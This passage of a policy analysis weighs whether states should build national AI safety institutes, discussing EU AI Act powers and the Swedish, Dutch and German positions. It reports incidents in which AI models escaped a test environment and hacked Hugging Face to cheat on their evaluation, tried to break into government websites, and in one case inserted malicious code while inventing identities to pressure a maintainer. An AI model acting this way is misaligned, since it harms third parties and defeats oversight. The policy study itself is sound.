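However, Article 88 does not forbid a member state to open an institute. The Commission's exclusive power covers supervision and enforcement. Anyone may study a model that is on sale, and a developer may agree to show a government a model before release. Germany, which is bound by the same Act, opened its institute four weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. Under the Act, a national institute cannot use the EU's rules for models to compel a developer to cooperate, so it would depend on developers'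 goodwill, as Britain's does.

### One regulator for one market

A frontier model sold in Helsinki is usually the same product as the one sold in Lisbon. If it gives useful help with growing a dangerous virus, it will do so in both cities, so a good test in one also applies in the other. Some results vary with language or local computer systems, but most of what an AI safety institute measures does not depend on the country it is in.

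Twenty-seven institutes would also compete for the same specialists. If each hired only twenty, they would need 540, around five times the technical staff of UK AISI. Europe probably doesn't have that many experienced evaluators available. Most of the institutes would be too small to test a model thoroughly.

Developers have reasons to prefer a single counterpart too. Each additional tester with access to a dangerous model increases the risk that somebody could steal that access or leak the results. When Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, the two sides still had to agree on how to keep that access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Few companies would want to negotiate such terms separately with all 27 EU member states.

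The strongest argument for relying on the AI Office is that it can compel developers to give it access to their models, a power UK AISI lacks. It can fine a developer that refuses, and the threat is credible because few companies would give up the whole EU market. A developer could much more easily leave a single small country that made its own demands.

The size of the EU market also leads companies to make voluntary offers. In May 2026, before the Commission could enforce anything, OpenAI was sharing a cybersecurity model with the AI Office, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI had a commercial motive. LaCasse observed in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that competitors were presenting themselves as alternatives while Anthropic held back. A small state would have had less to offer either company.

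Member states keep some influence under this arrangement. They sit on the Board that the Office consults before an evaluation, and they can pay for advice from members of the scientific panel. A government that accepts the argument for a single regulator would work to strengthen the Office. Hungary has done something like this by proposing that the EU place safety teams inside the frontier developers (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

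For a country the size of Estonia or Portugal, this is a better argument than the Swedish one about existing agencies, which requires a cybersecurity centre to do an evaluator's job. Its proponents accept that somebody has to test frontier models and say the EU AI Office should do it. Whether the argument holds depends on what the Office can do in practice.

### Models before release

The Act is a market law, so its powers over a model are weakest before the model is placed on the market, meaning first supplied in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Office therefore has no clear right to test a finished model that its developer has not yet released in Europe. UK AISI has often tested such models by agreement with their developers.

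In April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of Claude Mythos, which also set off a debate in Germany, to a small group of mainly American companies so that they could fix flaws in their software. A developer that limits a dangerous model to selected customers outside Europe may never place it on the Union market, even though the flaws the model finds also exist in European computers.

An accident in July raised the same difficulty. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They did it to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according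 to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Commentators disagree about whether the Act covered the case. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the New York Times called it a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts tests before release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones. The wording of Article 2(8) makes it easier to apply the Act to an escape by a model already on sale than to an escape by one still in development, which is the kind a government would most want to hear about early.

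### National security and confidential findings

Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves member states responsible for national security and exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Office can examine whether a model makes cyber attacks easier across Europe, but it has no mandate to find out whether the model can break into the Swedish armed forces' networks, and no government would give it the secret information it would need.

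A state that leaves frontier models to the EU AI Office delegates only part of the work, because the EU treaties leave national security with the member states. The Office's work overlaps with national security, since a model that helps to make a biological weapon is both a systemic risk under the AI Act and a matter for the security services. But if the Office decides not to investigate, the national government is still responsible for its own security.

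The Office may also not share its findings with member states or the public. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and public security interests. Developers would share little without such a guarantee, and some test results would help attackers if published. The Act allows the authorities to exchange information and circulate warnings, but Articles 88 to 94, which govern the supervision of models, do not require the Office to publish an evaluation or send the full results to member states. The Office must inform the Board of the measures it takes after an alert from the scientific panel, but this duty does not extend to what the testers found.

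Amended rules for AI systems require more disclosure. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and, when a member state has asked it to act, keep the national contact point informed, though without confidential details. The EU could extend similar rules to models, but until it does, the Commission will decide how much national governments learn about an evaluation.

Even a full report would reflect the developers' own choices. Martino Lena argues that the Office enforces definitions it has little power over. Developers partly decide what counts as a frontier model, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism applies to any evaluator who relies on company documents, but it applies more strongly to the Office because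 it starts from documents and tests later.

Fining a company is also a poor way to overcome a foreign government's restrictions. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer to ENISA had not yet led to access, following a US export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers were not yet in force. If they had been, Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands from the EU and the US, as it might from Britain and the US under a British statute. The EU would have had more bargaining power than Britain, but no guarantee of getting the model.

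### Staff and record by December 2026

In July, Stan reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 staff. By late September, the New York Times was reporting about 40 people in the Office's AI safety unit. That is less than half of UK AISI's technical staff, and the European figure may include lawyers and administrators. Outside experts can add to the Office's capacity, but its own staff still have to decide what those experts should test and judge how well they did it.

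Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's team of 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The same article predicts that a team of the current size will act mainly on complaints and will not check developers systematically. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls on the Commission to give the Office enough money, equipment and permanent expert staff, but this request is not binding and leaves the decision to the normal budget negotiations. The same regulation gives the Office more systems to supervise.

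The Office's spending on model testing and its contracts with outside evaluators are unconfirmed, and no evaluation under Article 92 is publicly known. The Office was quicker to seek information. It sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, Mätzler reported in December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

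The AI Office was still working out how to test models. In late 2026 it was seeking experts to advise on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. It also held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators need to be, which is covered in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scientific panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. These are sensible preparations, and four months is a short time in which to judge a regulator, but a government that relied on the Office in 2026 was relying on tests the Office was still preparing.

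The EU's tests of Mythos 5 in September took place at ENISA, not the AI Office. By May, Commission officials had sought access to Mythos for weeks without success and planned a trip to San Francisco to ask in person, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos ENISA received, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It is also unclear, according to the article, what would happen if the tests uncovered a serious problem. In principle, ENISA could alert the AI Office, which could then use its powers under the Act, but ENISA cannot itself make a developer change a model.

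Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was below the level he wanted. Uuk reported that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, promised to keep enforcing the rules and called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Her call for cooperation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Office makes such organisations unnecessary.

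National enforcement was behind schedule too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had given the Commission their contact point, according to 高. The Dutch government knowingly accepted that its implementing law would be late. Companies are bound by the Act's duties in the meantime, but the Dutch authorities do not formally receive their powers until that law is in force.

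### A finance ministry asks about its banks

Suppose an American developer releases a new model in the EU, and within days security researchers report that it is unusually good at finding flaws in banking software. The Dutch finance ministry wants to know whether the country's banks are in danger. Assume that the Dutch implementing law is in force and the supervisors named in the April letter have their powers.

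The ministry cannot demand anything from the developer, because the power to do so belongs to the Commission. It cannot formally ask the Commission to use that power either, since that right belongs to market surveillance authorities. Officials can read what the developer has published, write to the company or telephone the AI Office, but the Act does not oblige anyone to answer them. The ministry therefore turns to the central bank, DNB. DNB's options depend on how the model might harm a bank.

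A bank may have built its own program on the model, for example to assess loan applicants. DNB can investigate that program. If it cannot obtain information about the model, Article 75(3) lets it apply to the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant to whether the program complies. This is the firmest right a national authority has. But the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk lending systems until 2 December 2027, so DNB would have little to enforce before then. The Office's answer would also concern the loan program, whereas the ministry had asked about hacking.

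Alternatively, bank employees may use the developer's own chatbot, and DNB may suspect that it breaks the Act. DNB can send the Office a request through RDI, the Dutch contact point, naming the company, the facts and the rules it thinks the company has broken. Article 75(2a) gives the Office up to four months to say whether it will act. The Office could therefore wait until 10 May to answer a request received on 10 January, and attackers would have access to the model during those four months.

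The ministry is mainly worried about a third case, in which criminals use the model to break into banks. DNB would have no product to inspect and perhaps no offence to report, because a developer can follow every rule and still release a dangerous model. As a market surveillance authority, DNB can ask the Commission under Article 88(2) to use its powers over models where this is necessary and proportionate for DNB's tasks under the Act. But DNB's responsibility for protecting banks from hackers comes mainly from financial law, so the Commission could reply that the request falls outside those tasks. The article sets no deadline for a reply.

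If the Office takes up the case, it can ask for the developer's own test results. To run an evaluation because of the danger itself, it has to consult the Board and show that it is investigating a systemic risk at Union level. A threat to Dutch banks alone might not be enough. But banks in many countries use similar software, so Dutch officials would do well to collect evidence from other supervisors and present it to the Board. They could also take it to members of the scientific panel, who could choose to issue an alert.

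If the Office tests the model and finds that it can break into common banking systems, the Office can require the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model. That would protect Dutch banks even if nobody in The Hague saw the results. The Office can also issue a warning. But the ministry has no right to the report, and it cannot require the testers to try the specific software that Dutch banks use. If the Office decides not to test, the ministry cannot order it to, and the formal process ends there.

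The ministry would still have a quicker option outside the Act. It could ask the Dutch cybersecurity centre to buy ordinary access to the model and test it on copies of the banks' systems, with the banks' consent. Article 88 does not prevent this. The centre would need skilled testers, and it could test only the version on sale, with the developer's safeguards switched on.

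## The case for putting industry first, and doubts about catastrophic risk

A government may also decline to build an institute because it sees better uses for the money, or because it doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe. People often treat these as one argument, but the first depends on what a national testing body would achieve for its cost, and the second on how likely and how near the danger is. A finance minister who fears a disaster may still think that a small country can do little to prevent it, and someone who expects no disaster may still want to know whether the model in the tax office leaks personal data.

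### Sweden's strategy and its budget

Sweden's government set out its priorities in February 2026 in *Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026). It wants the country to be among the world's top ten AI nations, lead Europe in computing capacity and lead the world in using AI in public administration. In the foreword, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, argue that Sweden prospered because it applied new technologies quickly, from telephone exchanges to the IT companies of the 2000s. They write that applying the brake "has never been a recipe for success".

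Sweden's population is ageing, and a shrinking share of people of working age has to staff and pay for its welfare services. The government cites estimates that the public sector could save several billion kronor a year by using more AI. It wants AI to speed up permits and to give care staff, teachers and social workers more time with people. The tax and social insurance agencies are building a shared "AI workshop", where public bodies can develop and test AI tools on secure infrastructure. The workshop should be fully operational in 2030.

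The Government Offices of Sweden's *Action plan for Sweden’s AI Strategy* gives sums for some of the measures:

| Purpose | Sum in the action plan |
|---|---|
| Innovation programme for advanced digitalisation, including industrial AI | At least SEK 570 million in 2026 |
| AI research in clusters of excellence | At least SEK 100 million a year planned |
| Polar Connect, a planned data cable through the Arctic | SEK 25 million in 2026 |
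| Media literacy, partly to counter disinformation | SEK 2 million a year extra, 2025–2028 |
| Testing of frontier models | None |

These figures can't be added up to give a total for AI, because many measures have no stated sum and the largest item also funds other digital technology. Some of the measures without a stated sum are close to safety work. The government told the defence research agency, FOI, to prepare to analyse what emerging technologies mean for defence and security. It also gave the privacy authority more money for a sandbox where public bodies can try out AI, but neither measure requires anyone to test a frontier model.

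Sweden's AI Commission proposed an independent agency that would have cost SEK 30 million a year, about 5% of the digitalisation programme's budget for 2026. The government could therefore have paid for it without giving up much of its industrial policy. Finding specialists might have been harder, but the government did not cite cost or staffing as its reason for not creating the agency. It wrote that its measures addressed major parts of the Commission's proposals, but those measures did not include the agency.

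The government also did not say that it thought a catastrophe unlikely. The strategy mentions existential risk in only one sentence, in a passage on digital inclusion, where the government accepts that people's concerns about such risks "need to be taken seriously". It then proposes giving people guidance, information about existing rules and a basic understanding of how to use AI securely, with help from public libraries. These measures may reassure worried citizens, but the government would not learn from them whether the worry is justified. The strategy does not directly support the conclusion that ministers chose growth over safety, or that they privately dismiss the danger, though a critic might infer either from the budget.

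### What a country gains by testing imported models

Suppose Swedish testers discover that an American model gives hackers dangerous help, and the developer fixes it. Users everywhere benefit, but Sweden pays for the testing. If Sweden spends the same money on helping its hospitals use the model well, most of the benefit stays in Sweden. The testing provides what economists call a public good, a benefit that nobody can be kept from sharing. Governments tend to spend too little on public goods because each hopes that another will pay. With about ten million people and no frontier developer, Sweden has an obvious reason to let Britain and the United States do the testing.

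Relying on other countries' testing works only while those countries can get access to the models and share what they learn, and the interruption of Britain's access in September showed that neither is certain. A government that relies on others also has no say in what they test. British testers, for example, have no particular reason to examine how a model handles Swedish medical records.

Adoption also creates a need for testing. A hospital that gives an AI agent access to patient records has to know whether the agent summarises notes accurately, whether it will obey hostile instructions hidden in an email, and whether it will exceed its permissions when a task proves difficult. The two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July exceeded their permissions. The more a government wants agents to do in its hospitals and tax offices, the more such behaviour matters to it, even if nobody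 in that government expects an AI catastrophe.

However, a buyer can check much of this on the version it plans to buy. The Swedish AI workshop would not need unreleased models or biological weapons specialists to test agents for hospitals. The need for safe adoption therefore justifies a competent public testing team, but not necessarily a full AI safety institute. It would also be hard to show that an institute makes companies adopt AI faster, because prices, skills and data rules also affect the speed of adoption.

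The case for industrial policy is stronger when the danger is losing access to a model altogether. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (Aerdts, 2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs answered parliamentary questions about the worldwide loss of access to two of Anthropic's most capable models. The cabinet had received no warning. A Dutch testing body could not have kept the models running, but computing power and suitable models within Europe might have given users an alternative. Data centres would not have been enough without a model to run on them.

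Australia shows that a country can import its AI models, avoid heavy regulation and promote adoption while still wanting its own testers. According to the AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*, a comparison hosted by the University of Zurich, Australia imports AI systems and components and has rejected a law specifically for AI. In December 2025 its government chose a National AI Plan instead of the mandatory guardrails it had considered a year earlier. The plan aims to capture AI's economic opportunities, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe, and its safety measures include an AI safety institute.

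### New Zealand and Switzerland

New Zealand's government published its first AI strategy in July 2025. It chose to focus on using AI rather than developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, and it preferred light regulation under existing laws. It cited an estimate that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038. That estimate is a reason to adopt AI, but it does not show that spending a small part of the money on testing would hurt adoption. The sums New Zealand has set aside for adoption and for safety work are unconfirmed.

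In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to amend Swiss law sector by sector, instead of copying the EU's AI Act. It wanted to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights and increase public trust in AI. The decision concerned legal duties, and Switzerland could still open a safety institute, since Britain tests models without a general AI law. The Swiss budget for industry, adoption and safety work is unconfirmed.

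Switzerland also builds some of its own AI. In September 2025 two of its universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model. Apertus was well behind the leading models, but people who can train a large model already have some of the skills needed to test one. New Zealand would probably find it harder to assemble such a team, so the economic case for leaving testing to others is stronger there than in Switzerland.

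### The Dutch government's answer in June 2026

A committee of the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, asked the government in June 2026 what it would do if AI became more intelligent than people, and at what point it would stop or further regulate development. State secretary Aerdts answered on 16 June, in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, that there was no limit at which AI development would be banned. The cabinet was not planning for one scenario. It wanted to take the opportunities AI offered, reduce the risks, follow developments and adjust policy as the effects became clear.

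The letter put innovation first, since the cabinet wanted the Netherlands to become a leader in responsible AI. It listed investments in infrastructure, research, use and skills, and relied on the EU's AI Act for safeguards. The only new sum it named was €100 million a year from 2028 for lifelong learning, which may include training in AI. The government had reserved no money for the AI Deltaplan, a November 2025 plan to strengthen the Dutch AI sector. The plan proposes, among other things, an "AI Impact and Safety Institute" to inform politicians about the effects of AI on society. As Aerdts described it, that body would fail the main-task test for an AI safety institute.

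Aerdts's letter argues that nobody can predict how AI will develop, so the government should watch and respond. She did not rule out a catastrophe or call testing a waste of money. Watching and responding is sensible if the warning signs appear early and the government can recognise them. But some of the most important signs, such as a model behaving differently when it detects a test, would show up only in technical evaluations. A government that plans to watch closely therefore has a reason to employ testers, or at least to secure a reliable supply of other people's results. By November, when the cabinet presented its AI vision, it was studying the idea of an institute.

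### The Dutch threat analysis of December 2024

The Dutch general intelligence service (AIVD), military intelligence service (MIVD) and national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) had put the doubts about catastrophic risk in writing eighteen months earlier. In *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (AIVD, MIVD and NCTV, 2024), they expected AI to strengthen nearly every existing threat to the Netherlands. Hackers, spies, terrorists and criminals would need less knowledge, time and money to do what they already did.

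They were much less worried about loss of control. They found that AI capable of gaining control over people posed no threat to national security for the time being ("vooralsnog"), and they called the chance that such AI would ever affect national security very small ("zeer gering"). They expected the danger over the next few years to come mainly from people deliberately misusing AI.

The services argued that AI systems would be harder to control if they could survive on their own, copy themselves and adapt, but that no system at the time could do this. They noted that experts disagreed about whether AI could take control at all. They also said that no model matched the full breadth of human intelligence, and that most experts thought it an open question whether one ever would. In their view, everything that looked new in a model's output still came from old data, and they doubted that a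 model could have a truly new idea.

The services did not rule the danger out entirely, because recent research had shown that new models could perform some of the tasks relevant to escaping control. They also noted that nobody understood how modern language models reached their decisions, and called this a large and possibly dangerous shortcoming. This caution fits badly with their introduction, which states that AI will certainly not mean the end of humanity. The analysis treats the chance as very small but gives no argument that it is zero.

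The services offered little evidence for some of their sceptical claims. They attributed a view on human-level AI to "most experts", citing a 2021 report by the Dutch government's scientific council and two magazine articles from 2023. They also doubted that AI could produce new ideas, but Mythos Preview has since found long-overlooked software flaws and AI has assisted advances in mathematics, which both count against that doubt.

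A more basic problem is that the services assumed, before looking at any evidence, that AI is not itself a threat to national security and that the threat lies in how people use it and what they intend. This is a natural view for an intelligence service, which spends its time on hostile states and violent groups. But loss of control means that a system does harm nobody intended, so anyone who looks for danger only in human intentions will rate that risk low, whatever the models can do.

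The analysis is still useful evidence of what Dutch officials believed at the time, but it does not show that the government rejected an institute for that reason. The services discussed threats and took no position on whether the state should test models.

### A broader sceptical argument

The Dutch services borrowed the scientific council's comparison of AI to electricity, as a technology that spreads through the whole economy. The council expected AI to take decades to mature. Two American computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made a similar but fuller argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that models improve quickly, but think AI will affect society slowly, because organisations need years to change how they work and are careful with new tools where mistakes are dangerous. Society would then have time to notice and correct problems. They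 regard a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model as the most speculative of the dangers they discuss.

Sceptics of catastrophic risk also doubt that changing the model itself is the best defence against misuse. A request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether the user wants to advertise a product or steal a password. They think the main protection has to come from email filters, secure software and alert staff. If they are right, a laboratory that studies models in isolation will miss much of what makes them dangerous, and a government would do better to make its hospitals and power companies harder to attack. Sweden takes a similar approach to cyber threats.

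Critics reply that attackers and developers need not wait for ordinary organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can use a new model on the day of its release, even though a municipality may take five years to introduce an AI system. The later defences also work better against hacking than against biological weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor still want policymakers to reduce their uncertainty about AI, for instance by collecting incident reports and monitoring how people use the technology. A sceptic who shares their view could accept a small public team that evaluates models, provided it also studied how people use them.

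A modest institute also costs so little that it could be worthwhile even if the risk is small. The agency proposed by Sweden's AI Commission would cost about €2.6 million a year. If an AI catastrophe cost the country €100 billion, the agency would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 0.0026 percentage points, or about one in 38,000. Someone who puts the total risk at one in a thousand could still support it.

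A sceptic can answer that twenty Swedish testers would not reduce the chance at all, because foreign companies build the models and larger teams have already examined them. That may be true, but it repeats the economic argument and would apply equally if the risk were high. A better objection is that the calculation would also justify many other cheap precautions, such as larger vaccine stocks, and that nobody can measure a probability as small as one in 38,000. The calculation shows that a low estimate of the risk does not settle the matter, but not that testing AI should come first.

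### Official views after the incidents of 2026

On 24 September 2026, the three bodies behind the 2024 analysis issued a joint statement, *AI versnelt de dreiging* (AIVD, 2026), with the police, the public prosecutors, the national cybersecurity centre and the central government's information office. They warned that AI was speeding up and increasing the threat of cyberattacks on the Dutch government and society, and that attacks would become bigger, more complex and more frequent. They called on heads of organisations to prioritise cybersecurity immediately.

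In December 2024 the same services had written that the influence of AI on cyberattacks was not yet clearly visible. Within 21 months they had gone from describing a possible supporting role for AI to calling for immediate action. This change concerned misuse, which they had expected to grow all along. The published summary of the statement does not mention loss of control, so it does not show that their view of that risk had also changed.

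Two days later the current affairs programme EenVandaag reported that OpenAI models had tried to break into US government websites without instructions from their developers. In EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf* (2026), Laurens Dassen, who leads the small pro-European party Volt, said that AI belonged at the top of the political agenda and that he still saw too little urgency in the cabinet. According to the programme, politicians in The Hague had dismissed his concerns a week earlier in the year's main parliamentary debate. In June the cabinet had said that it would follow developments closely.

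A Christian Democrat member of parliament also asked in February about the dangers of autonomous AI assistants. *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026) records the question and the reply of 29 April. In August, two members asked about models that had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The state secretary replied on 5 October in *Antwoord op vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels* (Aerdts, 2026). On 10 September, Chris Stoffer's small Protestant party, the SGP, raised warnings by AI researchers, and *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s* (Aerdts, 2026) followed on 26 October. It is unconfirmed whether either October reply revised the 2024 estimate.

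Parliament waited between six and twelve weeks for each reply. Ministries have to consult one another, and they still would if there were an institute. But a developer can release a new model in that time, and the officials drafting the reply have to rely on what companies and foreign testers choose to publish.

The incidents count against only part of the sceptical case. OpenAI's models had a legitimate task, to complete an evaluation, and chose an illegal way to do it. No hostile state or criminal directed them. This contradicts the idea that AI endangers security only when its users intend harm. The incidents do not show that a model could survive for long outside its developer's control, let alone gain power over people. A sceptic can reasonably treat the break-in as a serious security failure at one company, which better containment might prevent.

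### The Senate's questions

Senator Nicolaï of the Party for the Animals made the most detailed challenge to the 2024 analysis. In *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï* (2026), put to five members of the government on 25 September, he quoted the finding that the chance was very small and asked whether the year's incidents had given the government reason to revise it. He also asked whether malicious people and states could still be treated as the main source of danger when an AI agent on a legitimate task chooses harmful methods its developer never intended.

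Most of his other questions were about the law. The government was consulting the public on a new act for the intelligence services, under which the AIVD would investigate people and organisations suspected of endangering the state. Nicolaï asked whom the AIVD would investigate if the danger came from an AI system's behaviour, and whether it would be the company, its directors, the engineers or the computers on which the system ran. He pointed out that the explanatory notes to the draft referred to AI's growing influence on national security, but the draft itself still described the AIVD's task in terms of people and organisations.

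He gave the example of an autonomous system that unexpectedly attacks Dutch critical infrastructure. The draft contains an emergency procedure for sudden threats, but he asked whether the services could use it if the case fell outside their ordinary tasks. Military intelligence might have the same problem, because part of its task concerns activities intended to harm the armed forces, and an AI agent might break into a military network without anyone intending such harm.

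If the law directs the services towards human suspects, they may never collect the evidence that would show whether the risk of losing control of AI has grown. A low estimate of that risk could then persist simply because nobody was responsible for checking it. Changing the law would solve only part of this problem, since the services would also need people who can test models.

It is unconfirmed whether the government has answered Nicolaï. The government could still defend the 2024 estimate, because a break-in during a test falls far short of a machine controlling people. But to do so convincingly, it would have to explain what evidence now supports the estimate, and in late 2026 most of that evidence would have to come from the developers or from institutes in other countries.

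## The case for a national institute, and the governments that changed course

A minister with her own testers could answer a question like Senator Nicolaï's using evidence they had gathered. Since late 2025, three governments that had no such testers have moved towards employing them. Australia announced an institute in November 2025, Germany opened one in August 2026, and the Dutch prime minister supported creating one in September.

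### Knowledge that ministers can use

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, urged the German government to create a national institute in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026). It considered Germany poorly prepared for models such as Claude Mythos, partly because ministers did not know in enough detail what frontier models could do. The institute would run controlled, reproducible tests on current and forthcoming models and report regularly to the chancellery, the National Security Council and the ministries for digital affairs, the interior and defence. It would look for dangerous abilities early, while existing agencies continued to defend networks.

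A government without an institute can read other countries' test results, many of which Britain publishes, but it may not be able to investigate the questions they raise. If British testers report that a model broke into a mock company network, an official in Berlin will want to know how closely that network resembles a German hospital's. Unless the official has staff who can change the network and run the test again, he or she has to ask the British, who have their own priorities.

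Pralle and colleagues add a legal reason. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market and by harm that can spread widely through it, so it does not cover one country's particular exposure, even though each country is responsible for its own security. They conclude that there is a case for German capacity alongside the EU AI Office, and that until Germany builds it, the country's ability to foresee dangers depends heavily on what foreign institutes are willing to share.

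A national institute would still depend on the developers. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that an institute needs access to a company's models and may lose it by criticising the company too forcefully. An institute can therefore test a model itself but may hesitate to publish the results. Companies can also mention government tests in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether they were satisfied with the response. Wählisch recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. These would protect the testers from their own ministers, but a developer could still stop cooperating.

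### Access through reputation

UK AISI's researchers have presented work at the leading AI conferences and published a study in *Science*. Bitkom believes that the large developers give the institute unreleased models because they learn something from its tests, and some developers told CFG much the same in 2024. This suggests that a smaller country can earn access through skill, even if it has no frontier developer and little power over foreign ones.

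UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release of Mythos, according to *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* from CERTAIN, a German research centre for trustworthy AI. Japan, Canada and South Korea already had institutes by then, so having an institute did not guarantee a role. A German institute would have to become much better than most existing ones before a developer had a scientific reason to involve it.

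Foreign governments are easier to partner with. Institutes exchange methods and sometimes confidential results, and they need to know whom to contact in each country. Germany's joint statements with Britain and France indicate that its institute should join this group. But BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, already had foreign partners and had published joint recommendations on AI programming assistants with the French agency ANSSI. A dedicated institute helps most when the foreign partner studies something that no German agency covers.

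### Pay and the freedom to hire

German law makes it difficult to pay specialists what they could earn elsewhere. The *Besserstellungsverbot* rule stops bodies that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues cite a report by the payroll company Rise, which found that pay for AI safety specialists had risen by 45% since 2023. That figure does not show what a German institute would have to offer, but few people doubt that experienced evaluators are expensive. UK AISI pays more than the rest of the British civil service.

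Bitkom favours a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government, as do Pralle and colleagues. The government would appoint the company's director and could give it instructions. Germany already has such a company in SPRIND, its agency for disruptive innovation, which funds risky research projects. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay staff more where there are compelling reasons. It can also carry 30% of its yearly federal allocation into later years or move it between projects.

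The legal form brings these freedoms only if parliament writes them into law. A separate company is also unnecessary, since UK AISI sits inside a ministry and still pays above the usual scales. The main advantage of a new body may be that it avoids disputes over pay among existing staff. If BSI paid its AI testers far more than the colleagues who protect government networks, those colleagues would probably complain, and some would probably leave.

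Bitkom thinks the best people are drawn mainly by an institute's mission, speed and technical quality, rather than by money. It wants the government to start by finding a technical head with an international reputation, who can then recruit a founding team. It notes that the British prime minister of the time personally helped recruit the first specialists, and asks for similar commitment in Germany.

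### Risks without an owner

Bitkom wants the institute to study four dangers: offensive cyber abilities, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. BSI is the obvious agency to study the first, but the others concern several agencies or none, and a single model may present all four. Once an institute's staff have a model running, they can test it for every danger without negotiating access again.

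Some dangerous models may also fall outside the category that the EU AI Office supervises most closely, general-purpose models with systemic risk. Pralle and colleagues give the example of genome language models, which learn from genetic sequences rather than text and might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They think an institute concerned with national security should examine such specialised models even if they fall outside that category. They also warn that a very wide definition of frontier AI could leave the institute with too much to do.

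An institute that tests dangerous models can itself cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, according to Wählisch, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. UK AISI itself discovered and disclosed the incident, and set out to change its procedures.

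If the most experienced institute can make this mistake, so can a new one with fewer staff. This should worry any government that plans to start with a dozen people, and it is a reason to build fewer and better institutes or to share secure facilities. It does not justify leaving all testing to developers, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests in the same month.

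### What BSI did before 2026

The German federal government already had a central contact point for AI, the centre of excellence that BSI set up in 2019. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the agency's work, divides the research into attacks on AI systems, the use of AI to defend computers, and the use of AI by attackers.

Much of this work was preparation for checking products. BSI wrote a catalogue of criteria that professional users can use to assess the security of cloud AI services. Starting in 2019, it worked with Germany's technical inspection associations on requirements for AI in transport, where a car has to recognise a traffic sign even if the sign is dirty or the camera is damaged. It held yearly workshops with the inspectors and a Fraunhofer research institute on how to audit AI systems. Its cryptographers also used AI methods to win an international code-breaking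 competition in 2020.

BSI also published advice for companies and public authorities that wanted to use large language models, and a report on how the models were changing cyberattacks. BSI concluded that they made it easier to start attacking computers, and helped attackers write malicious software and deceive people. Defenders could gain too, for example by analysing public information faster.

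It is unconfirmed whether any German government gave BSI's work as its reason for not creating an institute. Relying on BSI was reasonable as long as the main worry was an AI product that somebody in Germany would build, buy or certify. When a company submits a traffic-sign system, an inspector can check whether it does its job. With a frontier model, what other people can do with it may matter more, and they may already have the model by the time it reaches an inspector.

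BSI's report on cyberattacks came closest to an institute's work because it considered the attacker's side. But it assessed how the threat was changing in general, not how well a particular unreleased model can attack a network. BSI lists no measurements of that kind in its overview.

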